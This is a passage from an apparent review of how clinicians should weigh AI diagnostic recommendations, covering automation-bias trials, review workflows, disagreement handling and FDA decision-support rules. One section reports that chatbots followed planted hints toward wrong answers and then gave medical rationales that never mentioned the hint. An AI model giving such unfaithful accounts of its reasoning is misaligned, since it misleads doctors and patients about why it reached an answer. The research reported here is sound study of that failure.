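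The other 90% of the steps may still have contributed to the answer. A doctor who considers a patient's cough, fever and shadow on the X-ray will still diagnose pneumonia if someone deletes the cough, even though she took it into account. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound.

In their tests, accuracy over all the questions fell by one to five percentage points when a phrase was missing, so the removals did slightly more harm than good. They conclude instead that removing steps improved answers more often than it harmed them, which would be stronger evidence of empty reasoning. But they compare the rate of improvement among the few questions that each model first got wrong (eight for ChatGPT) with the rate of harm among the many it got right.

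*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 questions. One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Across all six models, 23% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

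Even that figure is hard to interpret. Rewording a question without changing its clinical content also changed the answers about 22% of the time, averaged over the six models, so some of the changes after a deletion probably had nothing to do with the deleted finding. Bolla and colleagues also found that cited concepts mattered less often when the answer was right (21%) than when it was wrong (40%), and suspect that models reach many right answers by shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, so removing one makes no difference, while a model that is unsure will change its answer after even a small edit.

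### Planting a hint

Redundant clues are less of a problem when researchers add something to the question instead of removing something from it. Afolabi and colleagues added a hint stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint named a wrong option, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it, and their rationales gave medical reasons for the wrong option.

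Barez and colleagues report similar results from general questions, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They add that other researchers say such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The hints were also much blunter than anything in a normal patient record, and not every irrelevant cue affected the models' answers. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models example questions whose correct answer was always option B, which barely changed their later choices, although the same pattern had misled older models.

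Still, a record often contains someone's opinion, such as a referring doctor's suspected diagnosis. These tests are good reason to worry that a model will repeat that opinion and present it as an independent conclusion. A doctor who then treats the referral and the model's output as two separate opinions is counting the same evidence twice.

Many researchers nevertheless treat the displayed steps as an account of how the model works. Barez and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 14 of the 35 on medical AI treated the steps this way.

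### Wrong advice to doctors with AI training

A doctor may notice that a recommendation is wrong whether or not its rationale is faithful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors in the study had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references.

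Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a margin of error of about six points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and in 76.1% with flawed advice.

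These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the doctors' scores in those cases must have been more than 20 points lower. That is a large effect, given that reading the advice was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice made the doctors worse than they would have been alone or only failed to help them. Jabbour's study of chest X-rays did measure unaided accuracy, and found that clinicians given biased advice scored well below it. The trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because all 44 doctors had received it. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested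 cues about the accuracy of the advice.

The fluent prose may not have caused the errors either, because no group saw the same wrong diagnoses without it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that confident language makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

### Adding prose to a skin diagnosis

A team led by Orson Xu at Columbia University compared the same kind of AI advice with and without a written explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. An image model made diagnoses from photographs of skin. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations after the image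 model had made its prediction, so they could not be a first-hand account of how the image model had reached it.

In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether 12 marks on the skin were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The table shows how its advice changed their accuracy.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
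| **Diagnosis only** | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| **Diagnosis with written explanation** | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The explanation still helped overall because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would do more harm than good if that AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

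The 153 primary care doctors had the much harder task of naming the disease from a photograph alone, without a list of options. AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 points on average, and wrong advice had almost no measurable effect. The written explanation helped them less than the diagnosis alone (17.7 points against 25.8), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the doctors' expertise as a firewall against wrong advice, but the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong advice could hardly have made them much worse. The researchers therefore gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. This supports the idea that experience is protective, but it does not show that doctors would resist wrong advice about diseases they normally recognise. The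 doctors in Pakistan scored high with good advice, so wrong advice could lower their scores much more.

The explanations more clearly helped the doctors judge when they were likely to be right. Without AI, their confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation was 0.49. That judgment can help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

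### Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence for displaying reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their experiment, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a short answer. Five ranked diagnoses, each with a brief justification, did not significantly improve accuracy.

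Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their belief that the steps helped radiologists recognise the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model.

| | Right diagnosis, correct explanation | Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short answer** | 90% | 81% | 31% |
| **Five ranked diagnoses** | 88% | 75% | 80% |
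| **Step-by-step reasoning** | 91% | 94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the steps were much better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those who saw the ranked list, but no better than those who saw a short answer. Part of their advantage came from the model being right slightly more often when it wrote out its steps (16 of the 20 cases) than when it did not (15). The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference, but it was not significant among only the cases where the model did equally well in every format.

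The most worrying figure is the 94%, because radiologists followed a correct diagnosis at least as often when the reasoning behind it contained errors as when it did not. They may have recognised the diagnosis themselves and skimmed the reasoning, which would be harmless here. But a doctor's agreement with the conclusion is then poor evidence that anyone has checked the reasoning.

### Why displayed reasoning might encourage deference

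*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* proposes an explanation for how displayed reasoning steps lead to deference. Phrases such as "I initially assumed" resemble a person thinking aloud, so readers start to treat the system as something that reasons. They defer to it when they also believe that it knows more than they do, since people do not let everyone who can reason calculate a drug dose. Computers' long-standing reputation for precision encourages the belief that the system knows more.

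The paper argues for its proposed path but presents no new data, and each finding it cites concerns only one step. In one study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Another found that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the sources. Both findings fit the proposed path, but people may also skip sources because they are in a hurry. To test the whole path, researchers could give clinicians the same facts and conclusion either as a train of thought or as an impersonal list, then measure how competent they think the system is and how often they follow it.

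The paper recommends actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This goes too far for clinicians. A written rationale is a poor guide to what happened inside the model, but unlike a bare diagnosis, it may contain claims about the patient and about medicine that a doctor can check.

### Whether a colleague's mistake would mislead just as much

Doctors also follow bad advice from each other. If a respected consultant had written the flawed recommendations in the Pakistan trial, scores might have fallen by as much or more. If so, the trial measured the ordinary effect of misleading advice, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

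To settle this, an experiment would have to give doctors identical advice, some of it wrong, and tell them at random that it came from a colleague or a language model. It would need a group without advice, to show how often doctors make the same mistakes on their own. It would also have to compare how often doctors follow the correct advice from each source, in case they accept more of everything from one of them. Comparing bare answers with answers that include reasons would show whether the written reasons affect what doctors accept.

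Gaube and colleagues did part of this in 2021, in *Do as AI say*. Human experts wrote all the advice about a set of chest X-rays, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI. This supports the objection, but the experiment predates today's chatbots, so it cannot show what long, fluent reasons add.

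A doctor should check consequential advice whether it comes from a consultant or a language model. The difference between the two matters more to a hospital than to a doctor with one patient, because a consultant's misconception affects the patients of doctors who ask that consultant, while a fault in a widely used model can mislead doctors in many hospitals at once.

### A routine for checking one recommendation

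The routine begins before the doctor reads the answer. She writes down what she thinks is wrong, the main alternative and what she would do next. For the transplant patient, she might write "high tacrolimus or rejection; measure level, then decide on biopsy". After reading the recommendation, she takes five steps:

1. Check the patient facts in the text against the record. The patient may have started clarithromycin last week, or the model may have picked up an old prescription.
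2. Open the source behind the claim that matters most to the decision. Make sure that it exists, covers patients like this one and supports the claim. If the text gives no source, look the claim up elsewhere.
3. Look for important findings that the text leaves out. If the patient has missed several doses, rejection becomes more likely, and a rationale that mentions only the antibiotic is incomplete.
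4. Find out what would change the answer. Run the case again in a new conversation without the nurse's guess, and then with a made-up normal tacrolimus level. Asking the model what would change its mind is less useful, because the reply is just another rationale.
5. Compare the recommendation with the note. If the doctor has changed her mind, she should be able to name the fact that changed it.

Before the fourth step, the doctor should repeat the original question to see whether the answer is stable, because answers can vary from one run to the next. If the answer stays the same after she removes a finding, other clues may have been enough to produce it. A change that should reverse the recommendation is a more informative test. If the model still attributes the problem to a high tacrolimus level when the prompt says the level is normal, its recommendation deserves little weight.

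Xu and colleagues tested part of this routine by randomly assigning participants to make their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. The order made no difference to final accuracy. Among doctors who read written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but with about 19 doctors in each group, that is a difference of only three or four people. The classification is also crude because it labels doctors deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. At 11.5% accuracy, most doctors who ignored the AI completely would also be labeled deferential.

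An earlier note will show the doctor that she has changed her mind, but not whether the change was for the better. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. The rankings became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so a high rating did not show whether the AI had helped. This is why the doctor needs a fact for the last step.

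Changing the case and asking again is an established way to test models, but the studies by Afolabi and Bolla do not show that clinicians make better decisions by doing it themselves. No one in the trials in Pakistan, at Columbia and among the radiologists was assigned to verify patient facts, open sources or search for omissions. The earlier finding that citations made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers indirectly supports opening the sources, because it shows that seeing a citation does not replace reading the source.

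Few doctors will have time for all five steps with every answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify. A hospital can make the first step easier by choosing a tool that links each patient fact to the dated entry in the record. A doctor with time to check only one claim should pick the one that would most change the plan if it were false. For the transplant patient, this is the claim that the tacrolimus level is too high, which the recommended blood test will check.

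## Ordering the review and settling disagreements

In the routine for checking a language model's answer, the doctor first writes a note and then reads the recommendation. This takes time, and a hospital could instead show the recommendation first, have the software alert clinicians only when it disagrees with them, or display the patient's data in an organised form without any recommendation. The table gives the likely effects of each arrangement. The entries on deference and distancing are mostly expectations, because the trials measured accuracy and time but seldom recorded why clinicians accepted or rejected advice.

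| Arrangement | Deference | Distancing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation first** | More likely, especially in a hurry | Less likely, because the clinician has no view of her own to go back to | Probably the least |
| **Own assessment first** | Less likely | More likely, because she already has a view | 1 to 1½ minutes more per case in one trial |
| **Alert only on disagreement** | Less likely, unless she takes silence for approval | More likely if many alerts turn out to be useless | Almost none on average in one trial |
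| **Information without a recommendation** | Less likely, though the display may draw attention to the wrong facts | Less likely, but she also gets no warning | No measurable difference in one experiment |

### Seeing the recommendation first or second

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the first two arrangements. Seventy American doctors, nearly all internists, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that had been given special instructions. One group saw the model's diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise them.

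| | Average score | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctors without AI** | 75% | Not compared |
| **Own assessment first** | 82% | 688 seconds |
| **AI first** | 85% | 631 seconds |
| **AI alone** | 87% | Not compared |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median rather than the average.

The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance, as the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, with a margin of error of about 8. This favours showing the recommendation first, but the model scored well above the unaided doctors, so anything that made them follow it more would probably have raised their scores. Because the researchers planted no errors in the advice, the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer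 when a recommendation is wrong.

The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's advice, so some of their improvement may come from looking at the case twice. The advice also did some harm. After seeing it, these doctors scored higher on diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

A second opinion from a language model may not be independent if the model has seen the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first and 3% when the AI had, even though the model had been instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. The trial may underestimate the value of forming one's own view first, because the doctors who did so got advice that partly repeated what they had typed. A doctor can avoid this by keeping her note out of the prompt.

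The 57-second difference in time was not statistically significant. When Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. At 92 seconds each, 20 patients would take about half an hour longer. A clinic could reasonably reserve this order for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

Many doctors change their answers after reading AI advice, even when they have committed to an answer first. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 doctors a video of a patient with possible heart trouble, played by a white man or a Black woman. After the doctors read GPT-4's advice, their scores rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. At first, only 12% had chosen to send the patient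 to the emergency department, the correct answer, while 62% had chosen a stress test within two to three days. When the researchers put the same case to a later version of the model, it sometimes recommended the stress test too, which would have confirmed most of the doctors in their mistake.

Averages don't show how differently individual clinicians react to AI recommendations. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, specialists made cancer treatment decisions before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They adjusted about half of their decisions, but in the lung cancer group two of the nine evaluators changed none and at least one changed all of them.

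Time pressure seems to strengthen whichever opinion comes first. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, review experiments with people who were not experts in the task. When people saw the AI's prediction first, those with more time moved further away from its wrong predictions. When people answered first, those with more time were more willing to give up their own answer and accept the AI's. Other experiments in the same review found that making people decide first can reduce their acceptance of both correct and incorrect advice. Deciding first protects against over-reliance but can cause under-reliance, so it suits a tool whose errors the clinician has a fair chance of catching.

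### Alerts only when the software disagrees

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, runs a tool called AI Consult in the background. GPT-4o reads what the clinician types and returns a green, yellow or red rating. The tool alerts the clinician only when it finds a likely error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

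The randomised trial that followed, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients independently after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

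An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 289 of these must have been partial responses, because clinicians followed the advice fully or not at all in only 427 cases. A compromise between the doctor's plan and the tool's is therefore not always sensible. However, the panel judged from records, and some clinicians may have had good reasons that they did not write down.

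The arrangement worked well in one case reported by Michigan Public (2026). A clinical officer said the tool had helped her find a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. After the alert, she listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. The examination took little time, and she did not need to understand how GPT-4o had produced the alert to do it.

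The weakness of this design is that clinicians may take the lack of a warning as approval. The software works from the clinician's own notes, so it may miss a problem if the notes are incomplete. If its output also tends to follow the clinician's opinion, as in Everett's trial, it may fail to flag a disagreement when it should. To use this design with a risk score like the one in Berlin, a hospital would have to ask doctors for their own estimates and set an alert for large differences. Nobody has tested this with the transplant tool.

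### Information without a recommendation

A display can help clinicians keep track of a patient without proposing a decision. Mastrianni and colleagues tested this with 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other clinicians who treat badly injured children. The participants watched 12 simulated cases, each based on a real patient, and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The spoken report in each case lasted about a minute and a half, and they had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide.

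In three cases they had no support, and in three others, a display collected the findings and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, the display also showed a risk level and a recommendation when the report ended. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

When participants saw both information and recommendations, their odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times those without support (margin of error 1.2 to 2.7). When they saw information alone, the odds were 1.26 times those without support, a difference that could be due to chance. The direct comparison between the two displays was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that adding recommendations is better than showing information alone. Neither display slowed the participants down.

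The recommendations also may not explain all of the better result. In a third of the decisions in cases with recommendations, participants had moved on before the recommendation appeared. The two displays were the same until that point, yet the answers that participants settled on during the report were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone. This comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out anyone who later corrected an early answer, but chance probably contributed to the difference too.

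Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations. Some thought the recommendations lacked nuance, while others distrusted them because they did not know how the system had been trained. One surgeon trusted colleagues more than the AI because "I know how my colleagues are trained". This objection is close to distancing, because it concerns the system and not the patient. Participants worried less about the information, although one pointed out that it could emphasize the wrong finding.

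In an emergency, an early recommendation is more likely to affect treatment, but the software has less information to base it on. A reasonable design would therefore show the organised findings from the start and add a recommendation as soon as there is enough data for a reliable one.

### A warning light based on other models

Any of these arrangements can include a cue for when the clinician should look harder. In the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others,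 with a range of uncertainty from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the color of the light. According to the registered plan for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is between that figure and 100%, and green only at 100%. If the usual accuracy is 80%, ratings of 90, 70 and 50 average 70 and produce a red light. Ratings of 100, 100 and 60 average 87 and produce an orange light, which doesn't show the physician that one model had serious doubts.

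If the models make the same mistake, the physician may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. If each of the three models overlooks one in five wrong recommendations, all three will overlook the same one only once in 125 times when their errors are independent, but once in five times when they always overlook the same ones. Models trained on similar texts could well share mistakes.

The trial was probably an easy test in this respect, because GPT-5.1 was checking errors that the researchers had added to the recommendations, whereas in a hospital it would be checking its own. A hospital could find out how much this matters by collecting real errors from its tool and seeing what colour each would have received.

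The 7.6-point gain is an average over good and flawed recommendations, and the physicians saw both cues together. The trial therefore cannot show whether the gain came from rejecting errors or which cue produced it. Displaying the accuracy figure alone would be much easier.

### How much to check when the tool is more accurate

Checking every disagreement equally closely would waste effort if one side is nearly always right. One view is that scrutiny should depend on how accurate the clinician and the tool are, and on whether they make the same errors. Suppose a clinician and a tool each answer a yes-or-no question about the same 100 patients, and the clinician gets 20 wrong while the tool gets 10 wrong.

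| | The tool's errors are all among the doctor's | They have no errors in common |
|---|---|---|
| **Disagreements** | 10 | 30 |
| **The tool is right** | 10 | 20 |
| **The doctor is right** | 0 | 10 |
| **Both give the same wrong answer** | 10 | 0 |

If the doctor also makes every error the tool makes, she should follow the tool whenever they disagree, because examining the disagreements cannot improve on its results. The 10 errors they share stay hidden because they agree on those cases. If they share no errors, investigating the 30 disagreements could in principle remove every error. Accuracy is the same in both columns, so a hospital needs to know how much the errors overlap as well as how many there are.

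*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, legal and ethical reasons aside, a person should take part at all if always following the AI gives better results. It describes the case where the pair does better than either alone as more interesting. This requires the person and the AI to make different errors, and the person to know which of them is right, which people often don't. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combining the two led to losses where the AI alone was more accurate than the human alone, and gains where the human was more accurate. The suggested reason is that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

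*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* found that adding a machine's predictions to one person's can work better than adding a second person's, even if the machine is less accurate than the people. But the researchers combined the predictions statistically, and a doctor who weighs them in her head may do worse.

Doctors and AI models can also make the same errors. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-4 recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the question gave survival rates, but in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. Doctors in earlier studies showed the same bias, but their gap was 34 percentage points, compared with GPT-4's 63. A doctor and a model given the same survival rates might therefore agree because they share this bias. GPT-4 is an old model, so the size of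 the effect may be different in current ones.

A tool's accuracy relative to clinicians can change with each new version. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of them. A rule for scrutiny based on last year's model may be out of date, and success on difficult written cases does not show how a tool performs on a ward. In Berlin, the doctors and the system found largely different rejections, so disagreements there are worth investigating.

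### Treating the tool as a second opinion

In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, the philosophers Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a simpler rule, under which a diagnostic system can confirm a doctor's diagnosis, but if it contradicts her, she should ask another doctor. The second doctor can exchange reasons with her and share responsibility for the decision, which software cannot do. In a summary of the proposal, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they recognise that a doctor might consult the system first and then fit her own diagnosis to its answer. They suggest software that responds only after she has entered a diagnosis.

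The main objection is that the rule treats agreement as harmless. In a commentary on the proposal, Jongsma and Sand argue that a doctor needs to justify agreeing with the tool as much as disagreeing with it. In the example with 100 patients, if all the tool's errors are also the doctor's, the rule sends 10 patients to a second doctor, but none of the 10 whom both have misdiagnosed. Kempt and Nagel could reply that a hospital cannot get a second opinion on everyone and that disagreement is a sensible place to start. That is true, but it only justifies using the rule to allocate colleagues' time, and doesn't justify trusting an answer because the doctor and the tool agree. The hospital should also review a random sample of agreements.

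Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add practical objections. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Waiting for another doctor could be dangerous, and that doctor might propose a third option. The disagreement might instead lead the first doctor to consider a short course of blood thinners, which neither the doctor nor the software had suggested. Both may be partly right, or both wrong, so choosing between their recommendations can be a poor way to decide on treatment.

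Requiring a second opinion for every disagreement with the system could also create an impossible workload. In most of the radiology cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the system's result differed from the radiologist's opinion, so most of the cases would have needed a second radiologist. It is more practical to call a colleague only if the disagreement could change treatment and a quick check has not resolved it.

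### What to do if the disagreement remains unexplained

The following procedure is for a doctor who has looked at the tool's explanation and still does not know why the tool disagrees with her. No trial has tested the procedure as a whole, and most of its steps are based only on reasoning.

1. **Recheck the inputs (untested).** Look for old, missing or mislabelled data, and for anything the tool could not take into account. Staff who spoke to Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, stressed what they learn at the end of the bed, such as how a delirious patient behaves.
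2. **Ask whether the patient falls outside the validated population (untested).** These are the kinds of patients on whom someone has checked the tool's accuracy. If this patient is different, the published figures may not apply, although the recommendation may still be right.
3. **Name what would settle the matter (some indirect evidence).** This could be an examination, a test or a change over time. If nothing could change the doctor's mind, she may be distancing herself.
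4. **Weigh the harm of each error (untested for this purpose).** Compare what happens if she wrongly follows the recommendation with what happens if she wrongly rejects it.
5. **Choose a reversible step (untested).** Prefer a test or an earlier appointment to a treatment that is hard to undo, as long as waiting is safe. Decide in advance which result will lead to further action.
6. **Consult a colleague (untested for disagreements with AI).** Let the colleague look at the patient's data before hearing either opinion.

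The indirect evidence for the third step comes from emergency physicians who checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* found that in subtle cases, after an AI alert, the physicians decided to order a CT scan for about two thirds of the diagnoses they had initially missed. A scan could settle the disagreement, so they did not have to choose between their own reading and the AI's. The AI was right about every image in the study, so the study cannot show how many needless scans false alarms would cause.

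Colleagues can help even if they know nothing about the software. One doctor interviewed by Clark and colleagues described making a decision and then having someone point out "a drug that was given or a blood test that's abnormal". The sixth step starts with the data because a colleague who has already heard that the score is red may look only for signs of rejection.

### The stable transplant patient with a high score

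The patient from the Berlin example feels well and has stable creatinine, but the score is red. The doctor first checks that the latest results belong to this patient and learns that the extra blood tests were for a travel certificate. This makes one input misleading, but she can't subtract its contribution from the score because the inputs interact. She also asks about missed doses, which the record may not show.

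Next she checks which patients the developers tested the system on. If few of them were taking this patient's drug combination, she has less reason to rely on the published accuracy. She would still not dismiss the score, because the drug combination does not show that the patient is safe.

A biopsy would come closest to showing whether the kidney is being rejected. A repeat creatinine test and tests for protein in the urine and antibodies against the donated kidney would give her some further information at less risk, but normal results would not rule out rejection.

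She can weigh the harms by working out how high the risk must be to justify each step. Suppose she and the patient consider a rejection missed until the next check-up four times as bad as a needless biopsy. If one in five such patients is rejecting the kidney, biopsying none of the five would miss one rejection, and biopsying all of them would mean four needless biopsies, which is equally bad. A biopsy is therefore worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%. If they consider the missed rejection 99 times as bad as a needless blood test, the blood test is worthwhile above 1%.

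In the earlier calculation, a warning raised the estimated risk from 5% to about 9%, so she orders the blood and urine tests and leaves the drugs unchanged. The ratios are personal judgements, and a patient with a high risk of bleeding might reasonably choose a higher threshold for the biopsy. The calculation also assumes that each test would find the rejection, so a less sensitive test is worthwhile only at a somewhat higher risk.

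She books an appointment in two weeks and writes down what would lead to a biopsy, such as a clear rise in creatinine or new antibodies against the kidney. Without this note, she might explain away the next result too. The score may reflect a long-standing risk and stay red for months, so she also decides when to stop the extra checks. After two sets of normal results, she might return to the usual schedule and look again if the score rises. If she still feels uneasy, she asks another nephrologist to review the last year's results without seeing the score.

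### An emergency with no time to investigate

Suppose a child arrives after a car crash and the display recommends a blood transfusion. The team leader sees a normal blood pressure and no obvious bleeding, and does not think the child needs blood. She does not have time to work through six steps, so some must be done before the child arrives. The hospital should already have checked whether the tool works for children of this age and told the team its most common errors.

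The leader compares the blood pressure on the display with the monitor, which takes a few seconds. If the display has the wrong figure, she has a good reason to disregard the recommendation. If the figures match, she asks which mistake would be harder to correct. A needless transfusion has risks, but severe bleeding can kill the child within minutes. Her main reason for doubt is also weaker than it looks, because children can keep a normal blood pressure until they have lost a great deal of blood.

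She has the blood brought to the bedside so that it is ready if the child gets worse, but she doesn't have to give it. She tells the team that the display recommends giving it and that she has doubts, so a nurse who has noticed a swollen abdomen has a chance to speak up. Meanwhile, she watches the pulse and repeats the examination.

If even that would take too long, she should choose the action that would do less harm if it turned out to be wrong, whoever suggested it. Here that probably means giving blood. She should not begin an irreversible procedure, such as opening the chest, on an unexplained recommendation that nothing about the child supports. If the harms are about equal, she can go with whichever side has the better record in similar patients, or with her own assessment if nobody knows which does. These defaults are untested, and a team should agree on them in advance so that the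 leader doesn't have to weigh the child's safety against fear of blame during the emergency.

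## Meeting legal duties and recording the decision

Regulators influence what a doctor can find out about the rationale for a tool's recommendation, and courts decide whether she is to blame if a patient is harmed.

### The American rule on reviewable software

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease normally counts as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence that it is safe and effective. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet. The table applies them to the Berlin rejection score, as if someone wanted to sell it in the United States. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the guidance, not an FDA ruling.

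| Criterion | The Berlin score |
|---|---|
| **1.** The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices that measure the body | Probably passes, because it uses occasional laboratory results rather than continuous readings |
| **2.** It works with medical information, such as test results or guidelines | Doubtful, because accepted sources may not support the relevance of the number of recent tests |
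| **3.** It supports a clinician's decision or offers recommendations | Fails as the FDA reads it, because a single score is a specific output, though the agency may choose not to enforce the rules |
| **4.** It enables the clinician to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software | Doubtful, because doctors may not understand what the number of tests means |

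The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the product is for, which inputs it needs, how they built and tested it, and on which patients. It also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the individual patient, including which data are missing. This guidance is not binding, and developers may enable review in other ways.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth criterion because clinicians cannot find out which facts it takes from the record, how the cases were distributed across the sites, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The program may well be accurate, but a clinician couldn't judge whether its results apply to her patients.

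Software that reads medical images fails the first criterion, so it counts as a device however well its developers explain it. The FDA can still authorise it even if clinicians cannot follow its reasoning. The reviewability rule therefore matters mostly for software that works with records and laboratory values.

### What changed in 2026

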